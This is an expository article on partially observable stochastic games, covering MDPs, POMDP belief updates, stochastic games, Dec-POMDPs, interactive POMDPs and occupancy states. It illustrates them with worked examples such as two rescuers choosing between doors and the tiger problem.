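# Partially observable stochastic games: a general model of several agents acting on incomplete information

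## Background: hidden states and games over time

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several agents who act over time in a changing world. Each agent sees only part of that world and has its own rewards, which are numbers that measure how well things go for it. The agents may be people, robots or programs, and they may share a goal, compete, or do some of both. Some authors call this model a "partially observable Markov game". *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) lists robotics, cybersecurity and air traffic control among the model's applications.

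The POSG combines two older models that extend the Markov decision process, in which a single agent can see the state of the world. The partially observable Markov decision process removes the agent's view of the state, and the stochastic game adds more agents, who can all see the state.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. At each step the agent sees the current state $s$, chooses an action $a$ and receives the reward $R(s,a)$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that knows the current state can't predict the future any better by remembering earlier ones.

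The horizon is the number of steps, which may be finite or infinite. Over a finite horizon, the agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards. Over an infinite horizon, that sum could grow without limit, so a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is usually multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that the discounted sum equals the expected total reward in a world that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, such a world lasts ten steps on average.

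A policy is a rule for choosing actions. With a finite horizon the best action in a given state can change as the end approaches. With an infinite horizon and a discount, the expected time remaining is always the same, so some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that its action depends on the state and not on the step number. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the most that an agent starting there can expect to earn, and it satisfies

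$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

The bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state the action leads to. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the equation to a slippery corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the middle cell has the value $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives 0.976. The first cell, one step further away, has the value 0.857. In larger problems, a computer can start from any guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

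### Partial observability and beliefs

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent no longer sees the state. After each action it receives an observation $o$, whose probability depends on the action and the state it led to. Multiplying this probability by the transition probability gives $P(s',o \mid s,a)$, the chance that the world moves to $s'$ and the agent observes $o$.

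All the agent now has to go on is its history, the sequence of actions and observations it has experienced. Reacting to the latest observation alone works badly. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, which would then do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. Remembering everything works, but histories keep growing. The standard solution is to compress the history into a belief, a probability distribution $b$ over the states. After action $a$ and observation $o$ the new belief $b'$ is

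$$b'(s') \;\propto\; \sum_{s} b(s)\, P(s',o \mid s,a).$$

For each possible new state, the agent adds up the probabilities of reaching it and observing $o$ from each previous state, weighted by the probability it had assigned to that previous state. It then divides the results by their total so that they sum to 1.

Suppose a rescuer knows that a victim is behind one of two doors, left or right, with equal probability. The victim does not move. Each time the rescuer listens, a signal indicates the correct door with probability 0.8, and errors in different signals are independent. The first signal indicates left. The weight of "left" becomes $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and that of "right" becomes $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Dividing by their sum gives a belief of 0.8 in the left door. If the second signal also indicates left, the weights are $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, and the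 belief rises to $0.64/0.68 \approx 0.941$. If the second signal indicates right instead, both weights are 0.16 and the belief returns to 0.5.

The same formula also accounts for changes in the state. Kaelbling and colleagues place a robot in a row of four cells, the third of which is a goal that it recognises on arrival. The other three look identical, and the robot starts with a belief of one third in each. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west, and walls at both ends keep it in the row. If it does not see the goal, its beliefs in cells 1, 2 and 4 become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt without seeing the goal, they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The belief in cell 4 rises because a robot that started west of the goal would probably have reached it by then.

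For a lone agent, the belief can replace the whole history. Rewards and transitions depend on the past only through the current state, and the belief contains everything that the history implies about that state. From the belief and an action, the agent can compute the expected reward, the probability of each possible observation, and the new belief that would follow each one, so it can evaluate any plan without the history. A rescuer who hears left, right, left arrives at a belief of 0.8, just like one who has heard a single left. If they have the same number of steps left, the same plan is best for both. The agent needs the full belief rather than just the most likely state, because beliefs of 0.55 and 0.99 point to the same door but may call for different actions, such as listening again at 0.55 and opening the door at 0.99.

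The POMDP thus turns into an MDP whose states are beliefs. Garrido-Merchán credits this theorem to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). A continuum of states replaces the finite set, which is a drawback, since even with two doors the belief can be any number from 0 to 1. But the value function has a simple shape. At any finite horizon, it is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief. If the rescuer must open a door now, and earns 1 for the correct door and 0 for the other, the value of believing with probability $b$ that the left door is correct is the larger of $b$ and $1-b$.

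This shape means that an extra signal can have no value. One signal raises the rescuer's chance of opening the correct door from 0.5 to 0.8, but a second adds nothing. It either confirms the first or returns the belief to 0.5, and the rescuer gains nothing by switching doors in either case. Three signals raise the chance to 0.896, because the rescuer can follow the majority, which is correct even if one signal is wrong. The POMDP needs no separate category for actions that gather information, because listening and opening a door are both judged by their effect on expected reward.

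### One-shot games

The probabilities in a POMDP describe a world with no aims of its own, whereas game theory deals with several agents who each have aims. Its simplest model, the one-shot or normal-form game, leaves out time and changing states. The game consists of a set of agents, each with a set of actions and a payoff function. All agents choose simultaneously, and every payoff depends on the joint action, the combination of all their choices. An agent may also randomise, in which case its policy (game theorists usually say "strategy") is a probability distribution over its actions.

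A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, the policies $\pi^*_1, \dots, \pi^*_n$ form an equilibrium if

$$u_i(\pi^*_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the expected payoff of agent $i$ and $\pi^*_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent who chooses the row.

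| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whether the other agent cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation.

The form of a solution depends heavily on how the agents' rewards are related, and there are three cases. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable choice, so in the only equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Unlike other games, zero-sum games have a value, written $\operatorname{val}$, which is both the most that the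 first player can guarantee and the least to which the second can hold the first. The value of matching pennies is 0.

A common-payoff game gives all agents the same reward, so their interests don't conflict, but they can still fail to coordinate. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents with three actions each earn 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. They lose 20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and any other mismatch earns them 0. All three matching choices are equilibria, even the one worth 4, because neither agent can do better by changing its action alone. General-sum games, the remaining case, place no restriction on the rewards. They include the prisoner's dilemma and most situations in which the agents have different owners or interests.

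### Stochastic games

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, added states and time to games. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. In a stochastic game, all agents see the current state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. Each agent $i$ receives a reward $R_i(s,a)$ that depends on the joint action $a$, and the next state follows the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. With one agent, this is an MDP. Badings and colleagues use a turn-based variant, in which the current state determines which single agent moves.

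Shapley's own version had two players and zero-sum payoffs. In place of a discount factor, *Stochastic Games* has a probability that play stops after each move, which can depend on the position and on both choices. If that probability is always $1-\gamma$, the effect is the same as discounting by $\gamma$. In the discounted notation, the value of each state to the first player satisfies

$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}_{a_1,a_2} \Big[ R(s,a_1,a_2) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1,a_2)\, V(s') \Big].$$

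The bracket is now a table with one entry for each pair of actions. Each entry combines the current reward with the discounted value of the future, and $\operatorname{val}$ is the value of the table as a one-shot zero-sum game. The equation is the same as the MDP's except that $\operatorname{val}$ replaces the maximum. Repeated application still converges to a unique solution, because changing every entry of a table by at most some amount changes its value by at most that amount, and the discount shrinks errors in the future values at every pass. Both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state, though these may randomise.

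The future can change how the players ought to act today. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a small example in which player 1 chooses top or bottom and player 2 chooses left or right. Top and left pay player 1 nothing, and the same choice comes up again at the next step. Bottom and right pay nothing forever. The other two combinations pay 1 at every step forever. If we scale total rewards so that 1 forever is worth 1, the recursion becomes

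$$v = \operatorname{val} \begin{pmatrix} \gamma v & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with the solution} \qquad v = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-\gamma}}.$$

When only the current stage counts ($\gamma = 0$), the value is 0.5 and player 1 chooses each action with probability 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 0.909 and player 1 chooses top with probability 0.909. Player 1 favors top because it can at worst cause a delay, which matters little to a patient player, while bottom risks losing everything permanently.

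Less of this holds outside the zero-sum case. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with the proof that equilibria in stationary policies also exist for many players and general rewards. But the table at a state may then have several equilibria with different payoffs, so no single number can replace $\operatorname{val}$. The problem becomes simple again if all agents but one follow fixed stationary policies, because the remaining agent can treat the others as part of the world and faces an ordinary MDP.

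A POMDP has a hidden state but only one agent, which never has to consider what others know or want, while a stochastic game has several agents that all see the true state. Games with hidden information already had a separate theory, as Harold Kuhn had described them as trees in 1953, the same year as Shapley's paper. The POSG combines a hidden, changing state with several agents. The textbook chapter *State Uncertainty* (2022) shows that it contains both older models as special cases. With a single agent it is a POMDP, and if every agent's observation is the true state it is a stochastic game.

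The two-door example already shows the difficulty of combining hidden states with several agents. Suppose a second rescuer arrives, who hears separate signals and must also choose a door. The first rescuer can still compute a belief of 0.8 about where the victim is, but the second rescuer's choice depends on signals that the first has never heard.

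## What a partially observable stochastic game consists of

A model of the two rescuers has to specify what each of them hears, and it should allow them to have different aims. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, plan for a model that does both. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in another version of the same paper, list its seven components:

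- a finite set of agents, numbered from 1 to $n$
- a finite set $S$ of states
- an initial distribution $b_0$ over the states
- for each agent $i$, a finite set $A_i$ of actions
- for each agent $i$, a finite set $O_i$ of observations
- the probabilities $P(s', o \mid s, a)$ that the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and to the joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$
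- for each agent $i$, a reward function $R_i(s,a)$

Planning methods usually assume that every agent knows all seven components. An agent doesn't know the current state or what the other agents have seen and done.

The probabilities $P$ govern both how the world changes and what the agents observe. Many authors write them as a product $T(s' \mid s,a)\, Z(o \mid s',a)$, where $T$ is the probability of the next state and $Z$ is the probability of the observations. $Z$ need not be a product of one factor per agent. Garrido-Merchán keeps the joint form because observation errors are often correlated. For example, if a passing truck drowns out the victim's voice, both rescuers are likely to mishear at once.

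### One step of play

Play starts in a state drawn from $b_0$. At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously. The current state and the joint action determine each agent's reward, and the next state and joint observation are then drawn according to $P$. Agent $i$ receives only its own part of the joint observation, $o_i$, and does not see the new state or the other agents' actions and observations. After $t$ steps, its history consists of its own $t$ actions and $t$ observations. Each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own rewards, discounted if the horizon is infinite.

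Bernstein and colleagues use an example in which two network nodes share a channel. Each node can store one message, and at every step it either sends or waits. If only one node sends a message, the message gets through and both nodes earn 1. If both send, the messages collide and neither node earns anything. After a successful transmission, the sender has a new message at the next step with probability 0.9 if it is the first node and 0.1 if it is the second. For example, if both nodes have a message and only the first sends, both earn 1, the second keeps its message, and the first has a new one with probability 0.9. Each node then receives a noisy observation of whether a message got through. The observation doesn't show whether the other node still has a message to send, which is the most useful information for choosing the next action.

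The agents need not observe their rewards. In the channel example, a node that saw its reward would know for certain whether a message had got through, and the noisy observation would be pointless. Because rewards often reveal something about the state, the definition keeps them separate from the agents' information. A planner can compute expected rewards from the model before play begins, and the agents can carry out the plan without seeing the actual rewards. If the agents do see their rewards, the modeller can include them in the observations. Research on learning sometimes includes rewards in the agents' information by definition. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), for instance, defines an agent's history as its past observations, actions and rewards.

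Definitions also differ in whether the agents observe anything before they first act. In the version above, they do not. Garrido-Merchán's histories start with an observation, and *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also has a joint observation at time 0. The difference is minor, because a modeller can add a first step in which actions have no effect and earn no reward. If rewards are discounted, the extra step reduces the value of all later rewards. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, add a step of this kind and divide the later rewards by $\gamma$ to compensate.

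### Policies and policy trees

A policy gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each history the agent may experience. Bovy and colleagues call a policy "behavioral" if it randomises separately at each history, and "mixed" if the agent picks a deterministic policy at random before play and follows it throughout.

An agent with a deterministic policy can work out its own past actions from its observations, so the policy only has to give an action for each sequence of observations. With a finite horizon, we can draw the policy as a tree. The root holds the first action, and a branch for each possible observation leads to the next action, and so on until the last step. In the channel example, a node's two-step tree might have it send first, then wait if it observes a collision and send again if it doesn't.

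With horizon $h$, the tree contains $1 + |O_i| + |O_i|^2 + \dots + |O_i|^{h-1}$ actions. Each of them can be any of the $|A_i|$ available ones, so the number of different trees is

$$|A_i|^{\,1 + |O_i| + |O_i|^2 + \dots + |O_i|^{h-1}}.$$

The number of actions in a tree grows exponentially with the horizon and is the exponent in the number of trees, so the number of trees grows doubly exponentially. The table gives the numbers for two agents who each have two actions and two observations.

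| Horizon | Actions in one tree | Trees per agent | Pairs of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ |

A tree for one more step consists of a first action and, for each observation, one of the existing trees. With two actions and two observations, each extra step therefore squares the number of trees and doubles the result. The number grows even faster with more actions and observations, and an agent with four actions and five observations has about $10^{94}$ trees for four steps.

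A single agent in a POMDP has just as many policy trees, but its belief allows it to treat many histories alike. Several agents have no equally simple way to group their histories.

Evaluating one particular combination of trees is much easier than searching through all of them. Let $\pi$ be the joint policy, $h$ the observations that all agents have received so far, and $\pi(h)$ the joint action that follows from them. The reward that agent $i$ can still expect is

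$$V_i^{\pi}(s,h) = R_i(s,\pi(h)) + \sum_{s',o} P(s',o \mid s,\pi(h))\; V_i^{\pi}(s',ho),$$

where $ho$ is $h$ followed by the new joint observation $o$, and the value after the last step is 0. Averaging the values at the start over $b_0$ gives the agent's payoff from the whole game.

A POSG with a finite horizon can therefore be treated as a one-shot game in which each agent chooses a policy tree before play begins and the formula gives the payoffs. The definition of a Nash equilibrium applies unchanged. But as Bernstein and colleagues point out, the payoff table is usually too large to work with directly. Even a small game with two agents, two actions and two observations per agent, and three steps has a table with 128 rows and 128 columns.

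### What the model contains

Several familiar models are POSGs with a restriction on one or two of the components.

| Restriction | Resulting model |
|---|---|
| There is one agent | POMDP |
| Every agent's observation is the new state | Stochastic game |
| All agents have the same reward function | Dec-POMDP |
| All agents observe the state and have the same reward function | Multi-agent MDP |
| There is one agent, which observes the state | MDP |

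In a stochastic game, every observation set $O_i$ equals $S$, and $P(s',o \mid s,a)$ is zero unless every $o_i$ equals $s'$. The agents must also know the first state. A fixed starting point or an extra first step can ensure this.

In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), the agents are a team with the same reward function, so a single number measures how good a joint policy is, and at least one joint policy is best. Bernstein and colleagues' channel problem is a Dec-POMDP because the shared goal of both nodes is to get as many messages through as possible. When the reward functions differ, a change of policy may help one agent and harm another, and generally no joint policy is best for everyone.

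Neither Dec-POMDPs nor stochastic games contain the other class, and Garrido-Merchán notes that they have only the multi-agent MDPs in common. A central planner can treat a multi-agent MDP as an ordinary MDP whose actions are the joint actions. The Dec-MDP is a subclass that lies between multi-agent MDPs and the general Dec-POMDP. In a Dec-MDP, the agents' observations together determine the state, although no single agent's observation has to. A team of robots is an example if each robot knows its own position exactly and the state consists of all their positions. The robots have to act without pooling their observations.

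### Variants of the definition

In a one-sided POSG, two players have opposite rewards and only the first lacks full information. In Bovy and colleagues' formulation, the first player's policy depends on its own past actions and observations. The second player's policy can depend on all states up to the present, both players' past actions and everything the first player has observed. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) notes that the second player is uncertain only about the action the first is about to take.

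In a turn-based POSG, as in a turn-based stochastic game, the current state determines who moves. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides the states between two players. Turn-based play is a special case of simultaneous play in which the action of the player whose turn it is not has no effect.

When everyone sees the state, taking turns can change a game. In matching pennies, the second player would see the first coin and always win. Hidden information prevents this, because the first player chooses a side, the state records the choice, and the second player chooses without observing it. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010), in *Randomness for Free*, show that turn-based games can imitate simultaneous ones in this way. They study two-player zero-sum games that one player wins if the sequence of states meets some condition. Their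 result includes one-sided games, but there the fully informed player has to move first, as it would otherwise see the other's choice.

Observations may be random, as in the definition above, or the state may determine them. Chatterjee and colleagues and Latha and colleagues use the second version, in which an observation tells a player which group of states contains the current one. This may look too restrictive for noisy sensors, but the modeller can move the noise into the state. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) does this for one agent by making the latest observation part of the state. With several agents, the new state is the pair $(s,o)$ of the old state and the joint observation, and the new probabilities are

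$$P'\big((s',o') \mid (s,o), a\big) = P(s',o' \mid s,a).$$

Agent $i$ sees only the component $o_i$ of the new state. No agent gains or loses information, and the rewards still depend only on $s$ and $a$. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) uses the same construction for the case where an agent and its environment receive different observations. The construction enlarges the set of states. With two doors and two possible signals for each of two rescuers, there are eight states, and each rescuer can only narrow the true state down to four of them.

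Chatterjee and colleagues show that the players' own choices can replace chance. To select one of $n$ equally likely next states, each player secretly picks a number from 0 to $n-1$, and the remainder of the sum after division by $n$ determines the state. A player who picks at random makes all $n$ states equally likely, whatever the other does, so neither can gain from manipulating the draw. Unequal probabilities also work. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the players draw one of five equally likely remainders, four of which lead to the first state and one to the second. With hidden information, the new game may be exponentially larger than the original. The method fails in turn-based games where both players see everything. Without chance, one side can always guarantee a win in such a game, so it can't reproduce a game that a player wins with probability 0.7.

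These conversions matter mainly for comparing results, because a model with turns or noiseless observations may be as general as one with simultaneous moves and noisy sensors. But the conversions change the number of states and steps, and therefore the time an algorithm needs.

### The two-rescuer problem

Garrido-Merchán gives a complete model of the two rescuers from the previous section, in which each makes a single decision. As before, the victim is equally likely to be behind either door, and a signal is correct with probability 0.8. Each rescuer hears one private signal, whose errors are independent of the other's, and enters a door without talking to the other. The shared reward is 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and a negative number $p$ if they split up.

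The problem is a Dec-POMDP because the agents' rewards are equal. It is not a Dec-MDP, because both signals are wrong at once with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so even pooling them would leave some doubt about the state.

Each rescuer has four deterministic policies: follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left or always go right. That makes 16 pairs. If both follow their signals, both are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they split up with probability 0.32. The expected reward is

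$$0.64 \times 10 - 0.04 \times 10 + 0.32\,p = 6 + 0.32\,p.$$

If both always enter the same door, they are right half the time and the expected reward is 0. The table compares these options for two values of $p$.

| Joint policy | Expected reward | $p = -20$ | $p = -2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow their signals | $6 + 0.32\,p$ | −0.4 | 5.36 |
| One follows, the other always enters a fixed door | $3 + 0.5\,p$ | −7 | 2 |
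| Both always enter the same fixed door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All remaining pairs have negative values. The rescuers should therefore ignore their signals and agree on a door in advance when $p = -20$, but follow their signals when $p = -2$. The best plan changes at $p = -18.75$. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, so whether they are worth using depends on the penalty for a split.

A planner who saw both signals and directed both rescuers would earn 6.0 for any negative $p$. When the signals agree, the planner sends both rescuers to the door they indicate. When they disagree, each door is equally likely to be the right one, so the planner sends both rescuers to either door, for an expected reward of 0. The planner would earn the same overall with only one signal, which is right with probability 0.8, because $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$. The second signal therefore adds nothing,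 just as it added nothing for the lone rescuer, and the planner's advantage comes from keeping the rescuers together. Rescuers who choose separately earn 6.0 less than the planner when $p = -20$ and 0.64 less when $p = -2$.

The correlation between the signals matters for the same reason. If the two signals were always identical, and still correct with probability 0.8, rescuers who followed them would never split up. They would earn 6.0 for any $p$, although neither would know more about the victim than before.

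If we change only the rewards, so that the rescuers compete for a bounty, the game is no longer a Dec-POMDP. In this version, a rescuer who alone finds the victim gets 10, two who find the victim together get 5 each, and a rescuer who enters the empty door gets 0.

Following one's signal is now the best policy, whatever the other rescuer does. After a signal for the left door, that door is correct with probability 0.8 and, if correct, gives a reward of at least 5, so entering it has an expected reward of at least 4. The right door is correct with probability 0.2 and, if correct, gives a reward of at most 10, so entering it has an expected reward of at most 2. When both rescuers follow their signals, each has an expected reward of $0.8 \times (0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10) = 4.8$.

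They could do better by ignoring the signals. If one always went left and the other always right, exactly one of them would always find the victim, and each would have an expected payoff of 5. But each would be tempted to break the agreement. The table shows the expected payoffs when each rescuer either follows the signal or keeps to the agreed door. In each cell, the first payoff belongs to the rescuer who chooses the row.

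| | Follow signal | Keep to agreed door |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow signal** | 4.8, 4.8 | 6, 3 |
| **Keep to agreed door** | 3, 6 | 5, 5 |

The competing rescuers face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better if both ignored their signals, but the only equilibrium is for both to follow them. Garrido-Merchán's rescuers also benefit from ignoring theirs when $p = -20$, but they can agree to do so because neither gains by breaking the agreement.

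## Why a belief about the state is not enough

A rescuer acting alone needs only a belief about where the victim is. With two rescuers, this belief is not enough, because the second reacts to a signal that the first has not heard.

A small change to the two-rescuer problem shows that the same belief about the state can call for different actions. Suppose that the victim sometimes shouts, so that both rescuers hear the same signal, and sometimes knocks, so that each hears a separate signal as before. The rescuers can tell a shout from a knock. Both kinds of signal are correct with probability 0.8, so a rescuer who hears either one from the left believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is behind the left door. The penalty for splitting up is 20. After a shout from the left, both rescuers should enter the left door, because each knows that the other heard the same signal and they won't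 split up. After a knock from the left, the probability that the other rescuer also heard one from the left is only $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, so they do better by ignoring knocks and entering a door they agreed on in advance, as in the original problem.

To choose well, a rescuer needs a joint belief about the door and the other rescuer's signal. After one rescuer hears a knock from the left, the probability that the victim is on the left is 0.64 with the other rescuer having heard "left" and 0.16 with the other having heard "right". The probability that the victim is on the right is 0.04 with the other having heard "left" and 0.16 with the other having heard "right". This joint belief is sufficient if the other rescuer follows a known, fixed policy. As Garrido-Merchán points out, the other's memory then becomes a hidden part of the state, and the first rescuer faces a larger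 POMDP.

But the other rescuer is choosing a policy too, and its best choice depends on what the first rescuer will do. Each has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, including the other's beliefs about its own, and so on without end. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, add that agents with different information form different beliefs, so their predictions may be inconsistent. An agent can tackle the regress of beliefs by modelling how the others reason, or a planner can avoid it by choosing everyone's policies together.

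### Interactive POMDPs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, take the view of one agent, $i$, that interacts with another agent, $j$. In their interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), the hidden state is a pair $(s,m)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $m$ is a model of $j$. The simplest models only describe $j$'s behaviour, for example by making all of its actions equally likely. An "intentional" model contains $j$'s belief, rewards and view of how the world works, along with the assumption that $j$ acts optimally given these. Agent $i$ can then predict $j$'s action by solving $j$'s decision problem.

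After taking action $a_i$ and observing $o_i$, agent $i$ updates its belief $b$ over these pairs:

$$b'(s',m') \;\propto\; \sum_{s,m} b(s,m) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m) \sum_{o_j} P(s',o_i,o_j \mid s,a_i,a_j)\; \mathbf{1}\big[m' = U(m,a_j,o_j)\big].$$

Here $U$ updates the belief inside $j$'s model, and the last factor is 1 if the result is $m'$ and 0 otherwise. Agent $i$ predicts $j$'s action from each model and updates $j$'s belief for every observation that $j$ might have received. It then weights the results by the probability of its own observation. The agents can't read or alter each other's models, so $i$ learns about $j$ only through what happens in the world.

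Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through an example in which two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives -100, and listening gives -1. A growl comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door, and the other agent will probably hear a creak.

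Suppose $i$ has no idea where the tiger is and knows that $j$ has none either. Solving $j$'s problem shows that $j$ will listen, after which $j$'s belief that the tiger is behind the left door will be 0.85 or 0.15. Agent $i$ also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. The table shows the probability that $i$ assigns to each combination of the tiger's location and $j$'s belief, before and after $i$ accounts for its own observation.

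| | $j$'s belief in "left" is 0.85 | $j$'s belief in "left" is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tiger on the left** | 0.425 → 0.7225 | 0.075 → 0.1275 |
| **Tiger on the right** | 0.075 → 0.0225 | 0.425 → 0.1275 |

Agent $i$ now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and with probability 0.745 that $j$ also favors the left. The second belief helps $i$ predict when $j$ will open a door, which would make earlier growls worthless as evidence. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare $i$ with an agent that treats $j$ as noise, always expecting it to listen with probability 0.8 and to open each door with probability 0.1. The two agents do equally well with one step to play, but with three steps the agent that models $j$ earns more, partly because its predictions are more precise. In one case it expects $j$ to listen with probability 0.966 rather than 0.8.

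In this example, $j$ has beliefs only about the tiger and treats $i$ as noise. If $j$ also modelled $i$, $i$ would need beliefs about $j$'s beliefs about $i$. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this nesting at a finite level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent. In general, an agent models the other only at levels below its own.

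Limiting the nesting to a finite level makes the problem computable, but the work still grows exponentially with the level. If an agent considers $M$ models at each level, solving a level-$l$ problem takes on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. The limit also makes the agent assume that the other reasons less deeply than it does, so it may mispredict an opponent who reasons more deeply. Unlimited nesting would not solve this. An agent that modelled the other perfectly would have to model the other's model of itself, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. With unlimited nesting, a computer can only approximate the optimal solution.

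For the rescuers, the result depends on where the nesting starts, and adding levels does not change it. In the original problem with $p = -20$, a level-0 rescuer who expects the other to pick a door at random does best to follow the signal. A level-1 rescuer expects the other to follow the signal and does best to follow it too, as do rescuers at every higher level. Two such rescuers earn −0.4. If the nesting instead starts from a model in which the other always goes left, rescuers at every level above it also always go left, and they earn 0.

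Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi see an advantage in letting an agent respond to whatever it believes about the others, without assuming that they play an equilibrium, of which there may be several. However, someone has to supply the agent's initial beliefs about the other agents' models.

### The occupancy state

A planner who chooses both rescuers' policies before play begins doesn't face this regress, because the planner knows how each rescuer will react to every signal. The signals themselves are still unknown at that point, but the planner can compute the probability of each combination of door and signals. This joint distribution over the hidden state and all agents' histories is the occupancy state, written $\xi$. Garrido-Merchán gives all eight entries for the two-rescuer problem, after the rescuers have heard their signals and before they act:

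| Victim's door | Both hear left | Only first hears left | Only second hears left | Both hear right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Right** | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

For example, the first entry is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. Separate probabilities for the door and for each signal could not replace the table, because they are all 0.5 and multiplying them would give 0.125 for every entry, ignoring the connection between the signals and the door. The table also determines each rescuer's private belief. If the first rescuer hears "left", the remaining possible entries are 0.32, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.08, and dividing them by their sum of 0.5 gives the probabilities 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.16 from above.

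At each step the planner chooses a decision rule for every agent, which is a function from the agent's possible histories at that step to actions. A policy is a sequence of decision rules, one per step. If $\delta(h)$ is the joint action that the rules give for the joint history $h$, then the next occupancy state is

$$\xi'\big(s',(h,a,o)\big) = \mathbf{1}\big[a = \delta(h)\big] \sum_{s} \xi(s,h)\, P(s',o \mid s,a).$$

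Once the planner has chosen $\delta$, nothing on the right-hand side is random. A belief in a POMDP changes unpredictably because the agent learns which observation occurred. The planner learns nothing during play and keeps a separate entry for every observation that might occur. For instance, if both rescuers listen a second time before choosing a door, then whatever they hear, the entry 0.32 splits into 0.2048 for two more signals from the left, 0.0512 for each of the two mixed pairs, and 0.0128 for two from the right.

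The agents' decision rules affect the joint probabilities of states and observations. *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) uses a tiger problem in which two agents share their rewards. If one agent listens and the other opens a door at the first step, the tiger moves to a random door and the observations carry no information, so each of the eight combinations of tiger position and observations has probability 0.125. If both listen, the probabilities range from 0.011 to 0.361.

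The expected reward of a step is also easy to compute from the table. The planner multiplies each entry by the reward that follows from it and adds up the results:

$$R(\xi,\delta) = \sum_{s,h} \xi(s,h)\, R\big(s,\delta(h)\big).$$

If both rescuers follow their signals, this gives $6 + 0.32\,p$, as before.

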